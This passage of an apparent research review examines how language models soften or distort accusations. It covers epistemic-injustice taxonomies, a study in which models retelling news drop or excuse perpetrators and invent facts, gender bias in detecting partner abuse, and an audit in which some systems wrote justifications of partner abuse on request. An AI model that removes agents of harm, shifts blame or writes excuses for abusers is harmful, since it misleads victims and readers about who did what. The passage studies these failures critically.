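Several philosophers and computer scientists have applied these ideas to AI systems, mostly without collecting data. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) distinguishes four types of epistemic injustice, two based on testimonial injustice and two on hermeneutical injustice.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
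| Amplified testimonial injustice | A model repeats prejudiced accounts from its training data | ChatGPT repeated the lie that victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting were "crisis actors" |
| Manipulative testimonial injustice | People use a model to discredit a group | Users of the forum 4chan shared instructions for making white supremacist memes with an image generator |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | A model misrepresents experiences that it has no means of understanding | An image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors broad American smiles |
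| Hermeneutical access injustice | A model gives some groups worse access to information | GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrikes in different languages |

Kay and colleagues took these examples from other people's research and journalism and ran no experiment of their own. The largest set of results is from NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation. In January 2023 it asked GPT-3.5 to write up 100 false narratives, and the model complied with 80 of the requests. Two months later, GPT-4 complied with all 100. Those models are long out of date, and the test measured how often they wrote falsehoods on request, not how they answered somebody's complaint.

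Two of the examples come closer to downgrading. When a user asked for propaganda in the voice of the Chinese Communist Party, ChatGPT described the camps where China has detained Uyghurs as "vocational education and training centers", replacing a well-documented allegation of mass detention with a public service. But the user had asked for the Party's view, so the example shows that a model can write this way, not that it does so unprompted. The airstrike study by Kazenwadel and Steinert didn't ask for one side's view. GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for strikes on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew. The account of the violence changed with the language of the question, although the facts were the same. However, the study measured death tolls and did not test whether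 the model kept an accusation.

Including deliberate manipulation also extends the concept beyond Fricker's use of it. Fricker insists that testimonial injustice is an honest misjudgement, like Greenleaf's of Marge. Ripley knows that Marge is right and deliberately feeds Greenleaf's prejudice, and Fricker thinks what Ripley does needs another name.

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) defines epistemic injustice more broadly, as any case of someone "being wronged in its capacity as a knower". Its classes come from the philosophical literature, and it reports no measurements. One class, contributory injustice, occurs when people wilfully refuse to use the concepts they would need to understand someone. The assistant that can define wage theft but writes about a payroll concern does something similar, though it is hard to call a model's behaviour wilful.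 Mollema also proposes a new type, generative hermeneutical erasure, in which language models gradually erode non-Western ways of understanding the world. Models could similarly erode the language people use to allege wrongdoing if millions of users got used to reading "workplace tension" whenever they described theft, but nobody has tested this.

The most useful of these concepts for analysing a downgrade is participatory injustice, which Christopher Hookway introduced in response to Fricker. Pozzi and De Proost (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, retell his example of a teacher who willingly answers students' requests for information but doesn't take up a student's question when it is meant to advance the discussion. The teacher refuses to treat the student as someone who can help work out the answer, even without disbelieving them. Pozzi and De Proost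 compare this with medical practice in which patients may report their symptoms but have no part in interpreting them. A shift to feelings puts the user in the same position, because the assistant accepts them as an authority on how they feel but gives them no say in establishing what the manager did.

Pozzi and De Proost apply the concept to Karim, a therapy chatbot that the start-up X2AI launched in 2016 for Syrian refugees in Lebanon and tested on only 60 people. Karim was a version of Tess, which supplemented human therapists in the United States, but refugees used Karim without professional supervision. Pozzi and De Proost argue that the design treated refugees as objects of support who could supply and receive information, rather than as participants in an inquiry into their own lives. They present no transcripts or interviews with Karim's users, and their suggestion that prejudice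 lay behind the design is speculation. Karim is also a poor guide to current assistants, which can discuss almost anything a user brings up.

An earlier commentary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2023), raises two worries about therapy chatbots, again by argument alone. The first is that an experience outside the chatbot's fixed categories will go unacknowledged, which has become less likely as chatbots have improved. The second is that a professional who takes over later will trust the chatbot's assessment more than the patient's own account. Better language skills don't remove this danger. If a company's assistant logs the timesheet complaint as a "communication concern", the personnel officer who opens the file will start from the downgraded version.

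### The argument, premise by premise

The case for calling a shift to feelings an epistemic injustice needs four premises.

1. The user made an accusation.
2. The assistant treated it as an expression of emotion.
3. The evidence did not justify treating it that way.
4. Treating an accusation as an expression of emotion without justification wrongs the accuser as a knower.

If all four are true, the assistant's reply wrongs the user as a knower. A parallel argument applies when the assistant treats the allegation as a dispute, with "one side of a disagreement" replacing "an expression of emotion".

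Kukla's own theory poses a problem for premise 1. If the listener's response helps to decide which act a speaker has performed, then a user whose accusation nobody receives as one may not have accused anybody, in which case the assistant hasn't misunderstood them. Burrow raises a similar objection to Campbell, who ties having an emotion to other people's recognition of it. Burrow argues that, on Campbell's view, an angry person whom others dismiss can't complain that they denied her anger, because there was no anger to deny. Separating what a speaker does from what they achieve by it solves the problem. A message that describes a manager altering hours to avoid paying overtime is an accusation by the standards of any competent reader, and it remains one even if the assistant's reply makes it fail.

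A more practical objection is that some users want comfort. Premise 1 is false for a few of them, because they are thinking aloud and would be embarrassed if anyone took their words as an accusation against the manager. But most people who want comfort about a wrong want the comfort to address that wrong, and a sympathetic reply can still treat what they said as an accusation, even for the employee who only wants to vent.

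Premise 2 assumes that the assistant can treat a statement as an accusation or as anything else. Many philosophers of testimony would doubt this. Pozzi and De Proost report a common view in the field that only persons can testify, because technologies have no moral character or well-being. If a chatbot can't give testimony, it may be unable to receive it either, in which case no hearer has misheard the employee. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) avoid this problem by asking whether a system's outputs function as if the system recognised the user as a knower, without assuming anything about whether it has beliefs. Their framework offers principles but no validated measure. The approach is still enough for premise 2, because a reader can check whether a reply keeps the act and the agent without deciding whether the model understood them.

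It is not enough for premise 4, since a wrong normally requires someone who is responsible for it. The obvious candidates are the company that trained the model and the organisation that deployed it. Suppose an employer's complaint form offers only two boxes, "stress" and "conflict with a colleague". The form can't listen to a complaint, but the people who designed it are responsible for leaving employees no way to report theft. A developer's responsibility is less direct, because nobody chose each of the model's replies and the developer may not know that it downgrades accusations. That excuse weakens once someone has measured the behaviour and told the developer.

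A defender of the assistant can object to premise 3 that the assistant has heard only one side. That justifies adding a word like "alleged", but not replacing the allegation with a claim that has even less support. The employee's message gave the assistant some evidence that the recorded hours were wrong, but no evidence that the employee felt undervalued or that the manager remembered things differently.

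Sometimes the evidence justifies a reply about emotion. A user with false beliefs of persecution may make a detailed accusation that no ordinary explanation fits, and an assistant then has good grounds to respond to the fear without endorsing the accusation. Premise 3 fails in such a case, so anyone who makes this argument has to show that the premise holds for each message.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Participatory injustice doesn't require a loss of credibility, since Hookway's teacher doesn't disbelieve the student. So a user can suffer it even if the assistant believes everything they say about their feelings. A harder objection to answer is that a language model has no prejudice, which Fricker treats as the cause of testimonial injustice. She wants to keep the concept strict so that it doesn't cover every unfair exchange.

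Fricker holds that stereotypes belong to a shared social imagination and can govern the behaviour even of people who reject them, so prejudice in her sense needn't be a conscious belief. A model trained on human writing could reproduce such a stereotype without holding any attitude. But a stereotype about women, or about cleaners, would make the model answer them differently from other speakers. If it downgrades everyone's accusations equally, prejudice against a particular kind of speaker doesn't explain its behaviour.

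Structural injustice doesn't seem to save the premise either. Fricker accepts Elizabeth Anderson's example of a court's list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated, so that the same white men keep testifying through no individual's fault. But Fricker says this sort of injustice works by never asking people to speak. Once an excluded expert speaks, the question is again whether a listener received their word with prejudice. The same question applies to the employee, who has already spoken. Mollema's broader definition doesn't settle the matter. His example of an isolated injustice is a person who refuses to believe that a woman has washed the dishes, but that refusal still rests on a prejudice that she never cleans up after herself.

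Supporting premise 4 would take a pattern across many replies. The institutional gap compares allegations against institutions with matching ones against individuals, so it varies the accused. But testimonial and discursive injustice depend on who is speaking, so a researcher looking for them would have to vary the user and keep the accusation and the accused the same. A positive institutional gap could still be relevant. Employees, tenants and patients usually have less power than the organisations they accuse, so a model that softened accusations against organisations would mostly be softening theirs. Fricker counts indirect as well as direct discrimination, and this might qualify as indirect, though she doesn't discuss such a case.

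Even without such a pattern, the user may have suffered distributive epistemic injustice. Fricker, who credits the idea to David Coady, describes this as getting less than one's fair share of a good such as education or expert advice. It requires no prejudice. An employee who asks how to recover missing pay and gets suggestions about self-care has missed information that a lawyer would have given them in the first meeting. If they can't afford a lawyer, that may well be unfair. But the unfairness then lies in the missing advice, and it would be just as great if the assistant had repeated the accusation word for word without explaining how to pursue it.

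## What happens to the perpetrator when models retell the news

The closest thing to a large count of downgraded allegations comes from news writing, where the original article is available for comparison and usually states who did what to whom. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had language models rewrite 2,000 news articles, then checked whether the new versions still held the same people responsible. Their dataset, ReTold-2k, is mainly relevant to agent deletion and contains no user complaints or advice.

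### Why a missing agent matters

In experiments, agent deletion leads readers to blame the person involved less. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students an account of a restaurant fire. Some read that Mrs Smith "had ignited the napkin", and others that "the napkin had ignited". Readers of the version with an agent blamed her more, and on average thought she should pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, against $689 in the other group. In another experiment, students also learned how much blame an independent panel had given her, and those who read the version with an agent still set her bill 26% higher than the other group did.

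Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Those who read that he "tore part of the bodice" would have fined him 53% more than those who read that "part of the bodice tore", and the wording had an effect even on people who watched the video. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two fire experiments. They confirmed the results in English, but in Croatian they found a smaller effect on blame and no effect on financial liability.

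Those events were accidents, or at least arguably so. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, tested the wording of a police killing on 2,402 people. Everyone read about the same incident, with one of four headlines:

- "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man"
- "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer"
- "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting"
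- "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting"

The two "officer-involved" versions cut the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by nine percentage points. The ordinary passive, which still names the officer as the killer, made no significant difference.

Older research suggests that the passive matters somewhat more. In *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995) had 54 students read mock crime reports. The men, but not the women, held perpetrators of violence against women less responsible when the report used the passive. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes an experiment by Niemi and Young, who wrote reports of a rape with either the victim or the perpetrator as the subject of most sentences. Readers were more likely to shift some responsibility to the victim when she was the subject.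 A report that mentions the perpetrator may therefore still have this effect if every sentence is about the victim.

The wording also affects what readers repeat. When Moreno-Medina and colleagues asked people to retell the story a few minutes later, 92% of those who had read the plain active version wrote that an officer had shot or killed the man. The figure was 16 percentage points lower among those who had read the "died" version. If assistants' replies have the same effect, an employee who reads about "discrepancies in your timesheets" may write to payroll about discrepancies and leave out the manager.

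Much of the news that models learn from already has this slant. In US television coverage from 2013 to 2019, Moreno-Medina and colleagues found obscuring language in 35.6% of stories about police killings and 28.8% of stories about killings by civilians. They included a civilian killing only if the story identified a suspect, so the reporters had someone to name. The difference was about twice as large when the victim had no reported weapon. Station ownership and local politics did not explain the difference, but the wording of police departments' statements partly did. This resembles an institutional gap in human writing, although the study did not compare matched pairs of killings.

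### Six distortions

Park and colleagues used three small, inexpensive models: GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models rewrote each article as a summary, averaging 304 words, and as a story of about 200 words in the voice of an assigned narrator, such as a victim, a perpetrator or a historian. The models declined to write 74 of the stories; Claude declined 72 of them. That left 1,923 articles with a summary and a story by the same model.

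The two models that had not written a given text then compared it with the article and looked for six types of distortion. The percentages below are averages over the three judges.

| Distortion | What changes | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing actor | A harmful act loses its agent: "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| Causal fading | A stated cause becomes a mere coincidence: people no longer die "from the shelling", but there was shelling and there were deaths | 2.4% | 16.9% |
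| Role reversal | The perpetrator and the victim change places | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claim laundering | Somebody's claim becomes plain fact, for example because "police said" disappears | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective omission | Important content disappears although there was room for it | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented addition | Facts or judgments appear that the article doesn't contain | 41.7% | 54.6% |

"Vanishing actor" is another term for agent deletion. Park and colleagues group it with causal fading and role reversal under the term "accountability distortion". Claim laundering can strengthen an allegation instead of downgrading it. When a model drops "police said" from an accusation, it removes a warranted qualification and presents an unproven act as established.

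A story told by a victim naturally leaves out things the victim couldn't have known. So for each distortion they found, the judges also decided whether the narrator's point of view justified it. They excused about a third of the distortions this way, and the percentages in the table exclude those. Under their instructions, no narrator's point of view could justify changing who did what to whom, or what caused what. Summaries have no narrator, so the judges couldn't excuse any distortions in them.

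The judges excused more than half of the selective omissions but under 4% of the faded causes. The second figure mostly reflects their instructions, which almost ruled out excusing a faded cause, so it is not independent evidence that these changes are indefensible.

### Why stories lose the perpetrator more often

Vanishing actors were about six times as common in stories as in summaries, and faded causes about seven times. The exact rates are uncertain because some judges were much stricter than others. For vanishing actors in stories, the average was 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between stories and summaries is more reliable, since every judge found at least 3.4 times as much distortion in stories. Counting only distortions that both judges found, the rates were 6.4% for stories and 0.4% for summaries.

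Grim subject matter doesn't explain the difference. At least one judge found an accountability distortion in 40.0% of stories and 9.5% of summaries about massacres and terrorist attacks, and in 23.5% of stories and 6.0% of summaries about neutral subjects such as trade and sport.

Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom that a story allows. This is plausible, but the stories were also a third shorter than the summaries and had a narrator, and the models were told to write prose vivid enough to illustrate in four storyboard images. Any of these could have led the models to leave out who caused what. An assistant answering a complaint has more freedom than a summariser but hasn't been asked for a vivid story, so neither rate applies to it directly.

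The summary results matter most for assistants that log or condense complaints. A personnel officer who reads a model's summary of the timesheet complaint would probably still find the manager mentioned, which is encouraging. But the summary might also present as fact the employee's allegation that the manager changed the hours.

Comparing a summary with its source also misses problems in the source itself. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". If the article used that phrase, the summary is faithful, and a judge looking for changes will find none. The paper proposes comparing the summary with a better alternative that the source still supports, here "police officers shot and killed him". It offers a definition but no measurements, so how often summarisers copy such phrases remains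 unknown.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) is less favourable to summaries. It examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, most of them now old, and found that larger models such as GPT-4 often framed events more than human summarisers did, especially in political news. But it counts any slant on the facts as framing, so a high rate could include summaries that make an event sound worse as well as ones that play it down. In the paper's example, a human wrote that shops had sold donkey and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model wrote of a "growing scandal".

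### An assault without an attacker

One article in ReTold-2k reports the arrest in Cagliari, Italy, of a man who "persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her". GPT-5.4 mini retold it in the voice of a neutral observer. In its version, the man invited the woman over to talk about their past relationship, and "as the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault."

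Caution about an unproven crime doesn't explain the change, because the article already has "allegedly". The new sentence is in the active voice, but its subject is the conversation, not the attacker. Readers can still work out who the attacker was, just as they can guess who fired in an "officer-involved shooting". Because a conversation takes two people, "escalated" also makes the assault look like the end of something they were doing together, as in the mutualising phrases that Coates and Wade criticised. Both judges found a vanishing actor here and called it unwarranted.

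Counting passives would not detect this. Parsing software found that 11.6% of the verbs in the original articles were passives without an agent, compared with 5.9% in the stories, so by that measure the stories are clearer about responsibility than the articles.

Claim-by-claim fact checking misses it for a different reason. It breaks a text into statements and looks for any that conflict with the source, but removing an agent, or the link between a cause and its effect, leaves no false statement to find. Park and colleagues ran such a check on 1,445 stories about events such as frauds, killings and attacks, and 562 contained nothing that contradicted the article. At least one judge had found an accountability distortion in 34.0% of those 562. The rate among all the stories on these subjects was about 37%, so stories that passed the fact check were only slightly less likely to have a distortion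 that a judge noticed.

The 34.0% figure is uncertain, however, because both judges agreed on a distortion in only 27 of the 562 stories, or about 5%. The true rate depends on how many of the distortions flagged only by the stricter judge were real.

### Who went easy on the perpetrator

For each unwarranted accountability distortion, the judges recorded whom it concerned and whether it made that person look more or less responsible. Of the 845 that concerned the perpetrator, the judges could tell the direction in 813, and 548 of those (67.4%) made the perpetrator look less responsible.

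| Narrator | Distortions | Lightened | Increased | Share lightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 42 | 35 | 2 | 83% |
| Rescuer | 82 | 67 | 14 | 82% |
| Survivor | 44 | 33 | 10 | 75% |
| Descendant | 49 | 35 | 12 | 71% |
| Historian | 48 | 34 | 8 | 71% |
| Neighbour | 43 | 30 | 12 | 70% |
| Perpetrator | 239 | 165 | 72 | 69% |
| Witness | 35 | 23 | 8 | 66% |
| Journalist | 37 | 21 | 14 | 57% |
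| Victim | 124 | 65 | 58 | 52% |
| Investigator | 23 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| Bereaved family | 79 | 30 | 44 | 38% |

Excluding perpetrator narrators lowers the overall share only from 67.4% to 66.5%, even though they supplied more than a quarter of the cases and would be expected to make excuses for themselves. The neutral observer was the most lenient narrator, which is concerning because an assistant usually writes in a similar voice. But this result comes from 42 detections, some of which may be two judges' reports of the same passage. Each article also had only one narrator, so the neutral observer may have been assigned articles that were easier to soften.

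The types of distortion counted also bias the result. Deleting the perpetrator from an act will rarely make the perpetrator look worse, and neither will most faded causes. The obvious way to make someone look worse is to invent something, but Park and colleagues count that as an invented addition, which the 67.4% excludes. The figure therefore shows which way models err when they blur who is responsible, but not whether they downgrade accusations more often than they upgrade them, because much of the upgrading would be excluded.

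### Judges who disagree

Pairs of judges disagreed 65.9% of the time when an accountability distortion involved the perpetrator, and 2.7% of the time in other accountability judgments. Park and colleagues conclude that the judges are competent and disagree only where the question is hard. But some of the gap probably comes from how the cases were counted. A judge recorded a perpetrator only after finding a distortion, so the other group contains all the easy cases in which both judges found nothing.

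Judges who found the same problem could still disagree about whom it made look better or worse. In a victim's story about a computer virus, two judges found that the cause had become less clear. One recorded that this made the perpetrator look worse, and the other that it concerned nobody in particular.

The three authors then relabelled 50 of the disputed cases themselves, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion occurred, the authors were unanimous in 13 of 32 cases. They describe this as converging, which overstates their agreement. Where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion was warranted, the authors were unanimous in 2 of 18 cases, slightly fewer than chance would predict. One author thought 15 of the 18 were warranted, while another thought 12 were not. The judges were given as settled the rule that no narrator may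 alter responsibility, but evidently even the authors, who wrote it, still disagreed about which distortions were warranted.

Some of this disagreement would disappear with assistants, because they have no assigned role that allows them to leave the manager out of a reply. Judges would still have to decide whether the evidence justified weaker wording, and they might disagree about that.

*Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) gives another reason for caution about model judges. Liu slanted 60 news articles in known ways while keeping the facts, then asked three models to identify the slant. They generally did worst when the slant changed who appeared as the actor. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0, 0.16 and 0.42, and the highest-scoring model also wrongly flagged three-quarters of the unaltered articles. These models saw only the slanted version, whereas the judges in ReTold-2k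 also had the original, which makes the task much easier.

Liu also asked the models to rewrite the articles neutrally, and they undid only 4% to 7% of the changes. Even when a model had correctly named the type of slant and whom it favoured, 93% of the changes stayed in.

Telling a model to put the blame back on the perpetrator can lead it to invent facts. In *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, Minnema, Lai and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, now a very old model, to rewrite sentences about murdered women to place more responsibility on the killer. In one sentence, someone asks how people are supposed to feel after "two deaths". The man in that case had stabbed his former partner and then killed himself. GPT-3, which was given only the sentence, wrote that he had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner.

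## Partner abuse: how gender and relationship change the label

The articles in the news-rewriting experiment already reported a killing, a fraud or an assault, so the models only had to keep that description. But people who write about a partner often describe what happened without calling it abuse. For example, someone might write, "My girlfriend reads my texts every night, and last week she threw a plate at me because I'd been out with friends." The model has to judge whether this is abuse or a couple who argue a lot. A model that recognises abuse less readily in some couples will turn more of their complaints into relationship problems, however carefully it words its replies.

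The World Health Organization defines intimate partner violence as any behaviour by a current or former partner that causes physical, sexual or psychological harm. This includes coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting that gradually restricts a person's freedom, sometimes without physical violence. Several researchers have tested how models interpret such behaviour by changing only one detail of a story, usually someone's gender or the relationship between two people. None of these matched pairs compares an institution with a private individual, so they provide no evidence about the institutional gap.

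### One story, four couples

Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, collected 475 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum with about 16 million members. They kept only posts about two people whose genders were stated and whose roles as victim and perpetrator were clear. A woman wrote about a man in 228 posts, a man wrote about a woman in 202, and the other 45 came from same-sex couples.

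A program then changed the pronouns, names and family terms to produce every post in all four gender combinations, which made 1,900 texts. Four models filled in a questionnaire on whether each text described partner violence, whether the perpetrator meant to exert power and control, and which kinds of unhealthy behaviour were present. The table gives the share of posts that each model labelled as partner violence.

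| Victim and perpetrator | GPT model | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, by a man | 16.2% | 19.7% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Man, by a woman | 12.2% | 16.4% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Woman, by a woman | 14.8% | 16.1% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Man, by a man | 17.1% | 19.9% | 35.5% | 36.3% |

The choice of model mattered more than the genders of the people in the stories. In stories about two women, the GPT model identified violence in 15% and Llama in 40%, while changing the genders never shifted any one model's rate by more than 9.5 percentage points. A user who describes the same relationship to two assistants may therefore get different accounts of it.

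Gender still had an effect. When the victim was a man, all four models recognised violence less often if the perpetrator was a woman. The GPT model had the largest relative fall, from 17.1% to 12.2%. Prama and colleagues call a female perpetrator a consistent predictor of lower recognition, but that holds across all four models only for male victims, as their own regression shows:

log(odds of "yes") = *b*₀ + *b*₁(woman victim) + *b*₂(woman perpetrator) + *b*₃(both women) + *u*

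Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of any other answer, and *u* accounts for some posts describing plainer violence than others. Because the equation has a separate term for two women, *b*₂ gives the effect of a female perpetrator only when the victim is a man. For the GPT model, this effect roughly halves the odds, multiplying them by 0.504. Multiplying 0.504 by 1.885, the figure for two women, gives the effect when the victim is a woman, which is 0.95, or almost no difference. The same calculation gives 0.76 for Grok, 1.16 for Gemini and 1.49 for Llama. So when the victim was a woman, Llama was more likely to identify violence if the perpetrator was also a woman.

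Llama's rates suggest a different pattern, as it finds violence more often in same-sex couples (36% to 40%) than in mixed ones (about 31%). The gap between a man's complaints about a woman and a woman's complaints about a man is 4.0 points for the GPT model and 3.4 for Grok, but less than one point for Gemini and Llama. The "digital double standard" that Prama and colleagues describe for men in mixed couples is therefore clear in the first two models and slight in the other two.

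Some of these figures are also unreliable. Gemini's results for couples of two women and couples of two men are identical to two decimal places on all ten measures. The models were set to vary their answers from run to run, so a genuine match is very unlikely. Gemini's odds ratios also imply equal rates for the two kinds of couple, which suggests that the duplication was already in the data used for the regression. It is also unclear which GPT model was tested. The model is GPT-5o in the text and GPT-4o in the table of odds ratios, and the citation is to a document about GPT-5.

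No expert judged which of the 475 posts described partner violence, so the GPT model, at 12%, may have missed many cases, or Llama, at 31%, may have labeled ordinary quarrels as violence. The researchers also grouped "unclear" answers with "no". If a model answered "unclear" more often when the perpetrator was a woman, part of the gap would reflect extra caution, though unequal caution about the same facts would still need explaining.

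Another result comes closer to a downgrade. The GPT model marked emotionally unhealthy behaviour in 26% to 31% of posts but intimate partner violence (IPV) in only 12% to 17%, although the World Health Organization counts psychological harm as violence. A reply based on those answers might tell the user only that the relationship is "unhealthy". But the wording of the questionnaire encouraged this distinction by including unhealthy behaviour "even if there is no IPV described", and much unhealthy behaviour in a relationship isn't abuse.

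The questionnaire also described each model as an expert in identifying abuse and referred to one of the two people as the perpetrator. A man who writes to an assistant about the thrown plate gives it no such prompting, so the response might be weaker than in these results. It might also be stronger, because an assistant can take abuse seriously in its advice without labelling it "violence".

### When the person affected is a woman

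*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection, 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. People post on this Reddit forum to ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, whereas the writers in the partner-violence study were the victims.

GPT-4o rewrote each post in the four gender combinations, and four models judged every version: GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-32B and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum's verdicts agreed, so most readers found these conflicts fairly easy to judge.

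Making the writer a woman cut the odds that the models blamed the writer by 9% to 52%. Making the other person a woman had a far larger effect, multiplying those odds by between 2.7 (Qwen) and 9.2 (GPT-5 mini). In one post, a man had refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree would justify the extra rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

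Gender did not decide most cases, despite the odds ratio of 9.2. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 50% chance that a model blames the writer of a post to about 90%, but raises a 1% chance to only about 8.5%. The chance therefore changes most in borderline cases, and most posts weren't borderline. Across all the comparisons, changing one person's gender altered 5.2% of Llama's verdicts and 19.1% of Qwen's. Some of those changes went against women, and after subtracting them the net shift in women's favour was between 1.7% and 5.2% of comparisons.

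Sharma and colleagues also asked the models to rate the other person on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was a woman, the models rated sympathy for her 0.42 to 0.50 points higher, her share of responsibility 0.34 to 0.55 points lower, and the harm she suffered 0.29 to 0.47 points higher, though the events were the same. Verdicts that turned against the writer tended to come with higher ratings for sympathy, harm and reasonableness, but the models gave these ratings separately, so the ratings don't show what caused the verdicts.

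This study has an outside standard of a kind, because the forum's readers had voted on each original post. In some cases, Llama excused the writer when the other person was a man but blamed the writer when the other person was a woman. Readers had blamed the writer in 44.3% of these cases, compared with 17.4% of posts where the verdict stayed the same. In that 44.3%, Llama excused conduct towards a man that readers had condemned, which looks like a failure to recognise a wrong. In the other 55.7%, readers had sided with the writer, so the mistake, if there was one, was blaming the writer for how they treated a woman. The same gender effect can therefore produce both downgrades and upgrades. The readers aren't a neutral standard, though, since they knew the original genders and may favour women themselves.

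### Where the results agree

Comparing the two studies requires matching people by their role in the story, regardless of who wrote the post. The figures below are the factors by which the odds changed across the four models in each study, each relative to a story about two men.

| Change to the story | Odds of seeing partner violence | Odds of blaming the person judged |
|---|---|---|
| The person who acted becomes a woman | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0.48 to 0.91 |
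| The person affected becomes a woman | 0.79 to 1.00 | 2.7 to 9.2 |

Both studies found that models judge a woman's conduct towards a man more leniently than a man's. In the first study, the man in the thrown-plate example gets the lowest rate of recognition from three of the four models, and nearly the lowest from Grok. The second study's results suggest that his girlfriend would be the least likely to be blamed if she told the story herself.

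The two studies found different effects when the victim was a woman. Blame increased greatly in the second study, but recognition of a man's violence never increased in the first, and it fell for Llama and Gemini.

The results may differ partly because the models were answering different questions. Sympathy alone can shift a verdict on who was wrong, but a label of partner violence also requires an act that counts as violence. A model can blame a man for refusing to move for his girlfriend's degree without calling him violent. Who tells the story may also matter. A victim who writes the post has already made their own case, so being a woman may make little further difference. But in the second study, the affected person appears only in the account of someone who wants to be excused. Neither explanation has been tested, and the studies also used different models.

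A third possibility is that the models were responding to whether the couple was gay or straight. Changing one partner's gender changes that too, so the effects of gender and sexuality get mixed together. Sharma and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis on 6,855 posts about friends, relatives, colleagues and other people who weren't romantic partners. Making the affected person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2. So sexuality can't explain all of their result, although the effect was smaller outside romance. The same check is impossible for partner violence, because every story is about a couple.

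### Partner or stranger

Historically, how people label an assault has depended on the relationship between the people involved as well as their gender. Under Anglo-American common law, a husband could physically punish his wife as long as he did not permanently injure her. Courts rejected that right in the nineteenth century, but Siegel argues in *The Rule of Love* that American law kept treating wife beating differently from other assaults for another century.

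The legal scholar Elizabeth Schneider called the idea behind this "the violence of privacy" in a 1991 article. She argues that people treat the home as a private place where outsiders should hesitate to interfere, and that this hesitation protects the violence inside it. This can happen even where the law forbids a man to hit his wife, if police officers, judges and neighbours want more evidence or a worse injury before they act than they would if he had hit a stranger. Her argument is therefore about the threshold at which people start to treat a private matter as a public wrong.

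Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch looked for a similar threshold in AI systems in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026). In December 2025, they asked six systems to write justifications of digital abuse, such as tracking someone or threatening them online, from the abuser's point of view. They prepared 300 pairs of requests for each system. The requests in each pair were identical except that one described the victim as an intimate partner and the other as a stranger or slight acquaintance. An answer counted as compliance if it supplied the justification, even with a warning.

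ChatGPT 5.2 complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 10.8 times as often. The other four systems, from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Google, complied with nearly every request in both versions, so comparing the versions couldn't reveal a difference.

These factors don't measure how often the systems help abusers. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose more pairs from the kinds of request that the systems had failed to refuse in an earlier round. This makes a difference easier to detect, but most of those earlier failures involved partners, so it may also have made the difference look larger than it would in a fresh set of requests. The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, because the wording within each pair was the same and chance alone was very unlikely to produce such a lopsided split.

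Some partners share their locations by agreement, and strangers rarely do, so a system might reasonably be slower to identify abuse when a request involves a couple. This no longer applies once the request makes clear that the victim objects, because a wife who has refused to let her husband track her phone has the same right to be left alone as a woman he has never met.

The experiment supports Schneider's thesis to the extent that a word for an intimate partner raised the threshold at which two systems treated conduct as abuse. It didn't directly test how those systems answer victims. The person making the request was the abuser, nobody had made an allegation, and the audit measured only whether the system would refuse. A system might write an excuse for a controlling husband and still tell his wife, in another conversation, that he is controlling her. It would weaken her allegation only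 if it also applied the higher threshold when interpreting complaints, which the audit didn't examine.

### What survivors get in reply

Some research does examine how models respond to people who have suffered abuse. In *Reproduced by the Machine*, Peleg-Koriat and colleagues (2026) studied answers about intimate images shared without consent, looking for rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse sexual offenders or blame their victims. They gave ten short scenarios to Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and varied the length of the relationship, the victim's part in events and how much of the body the images showed.

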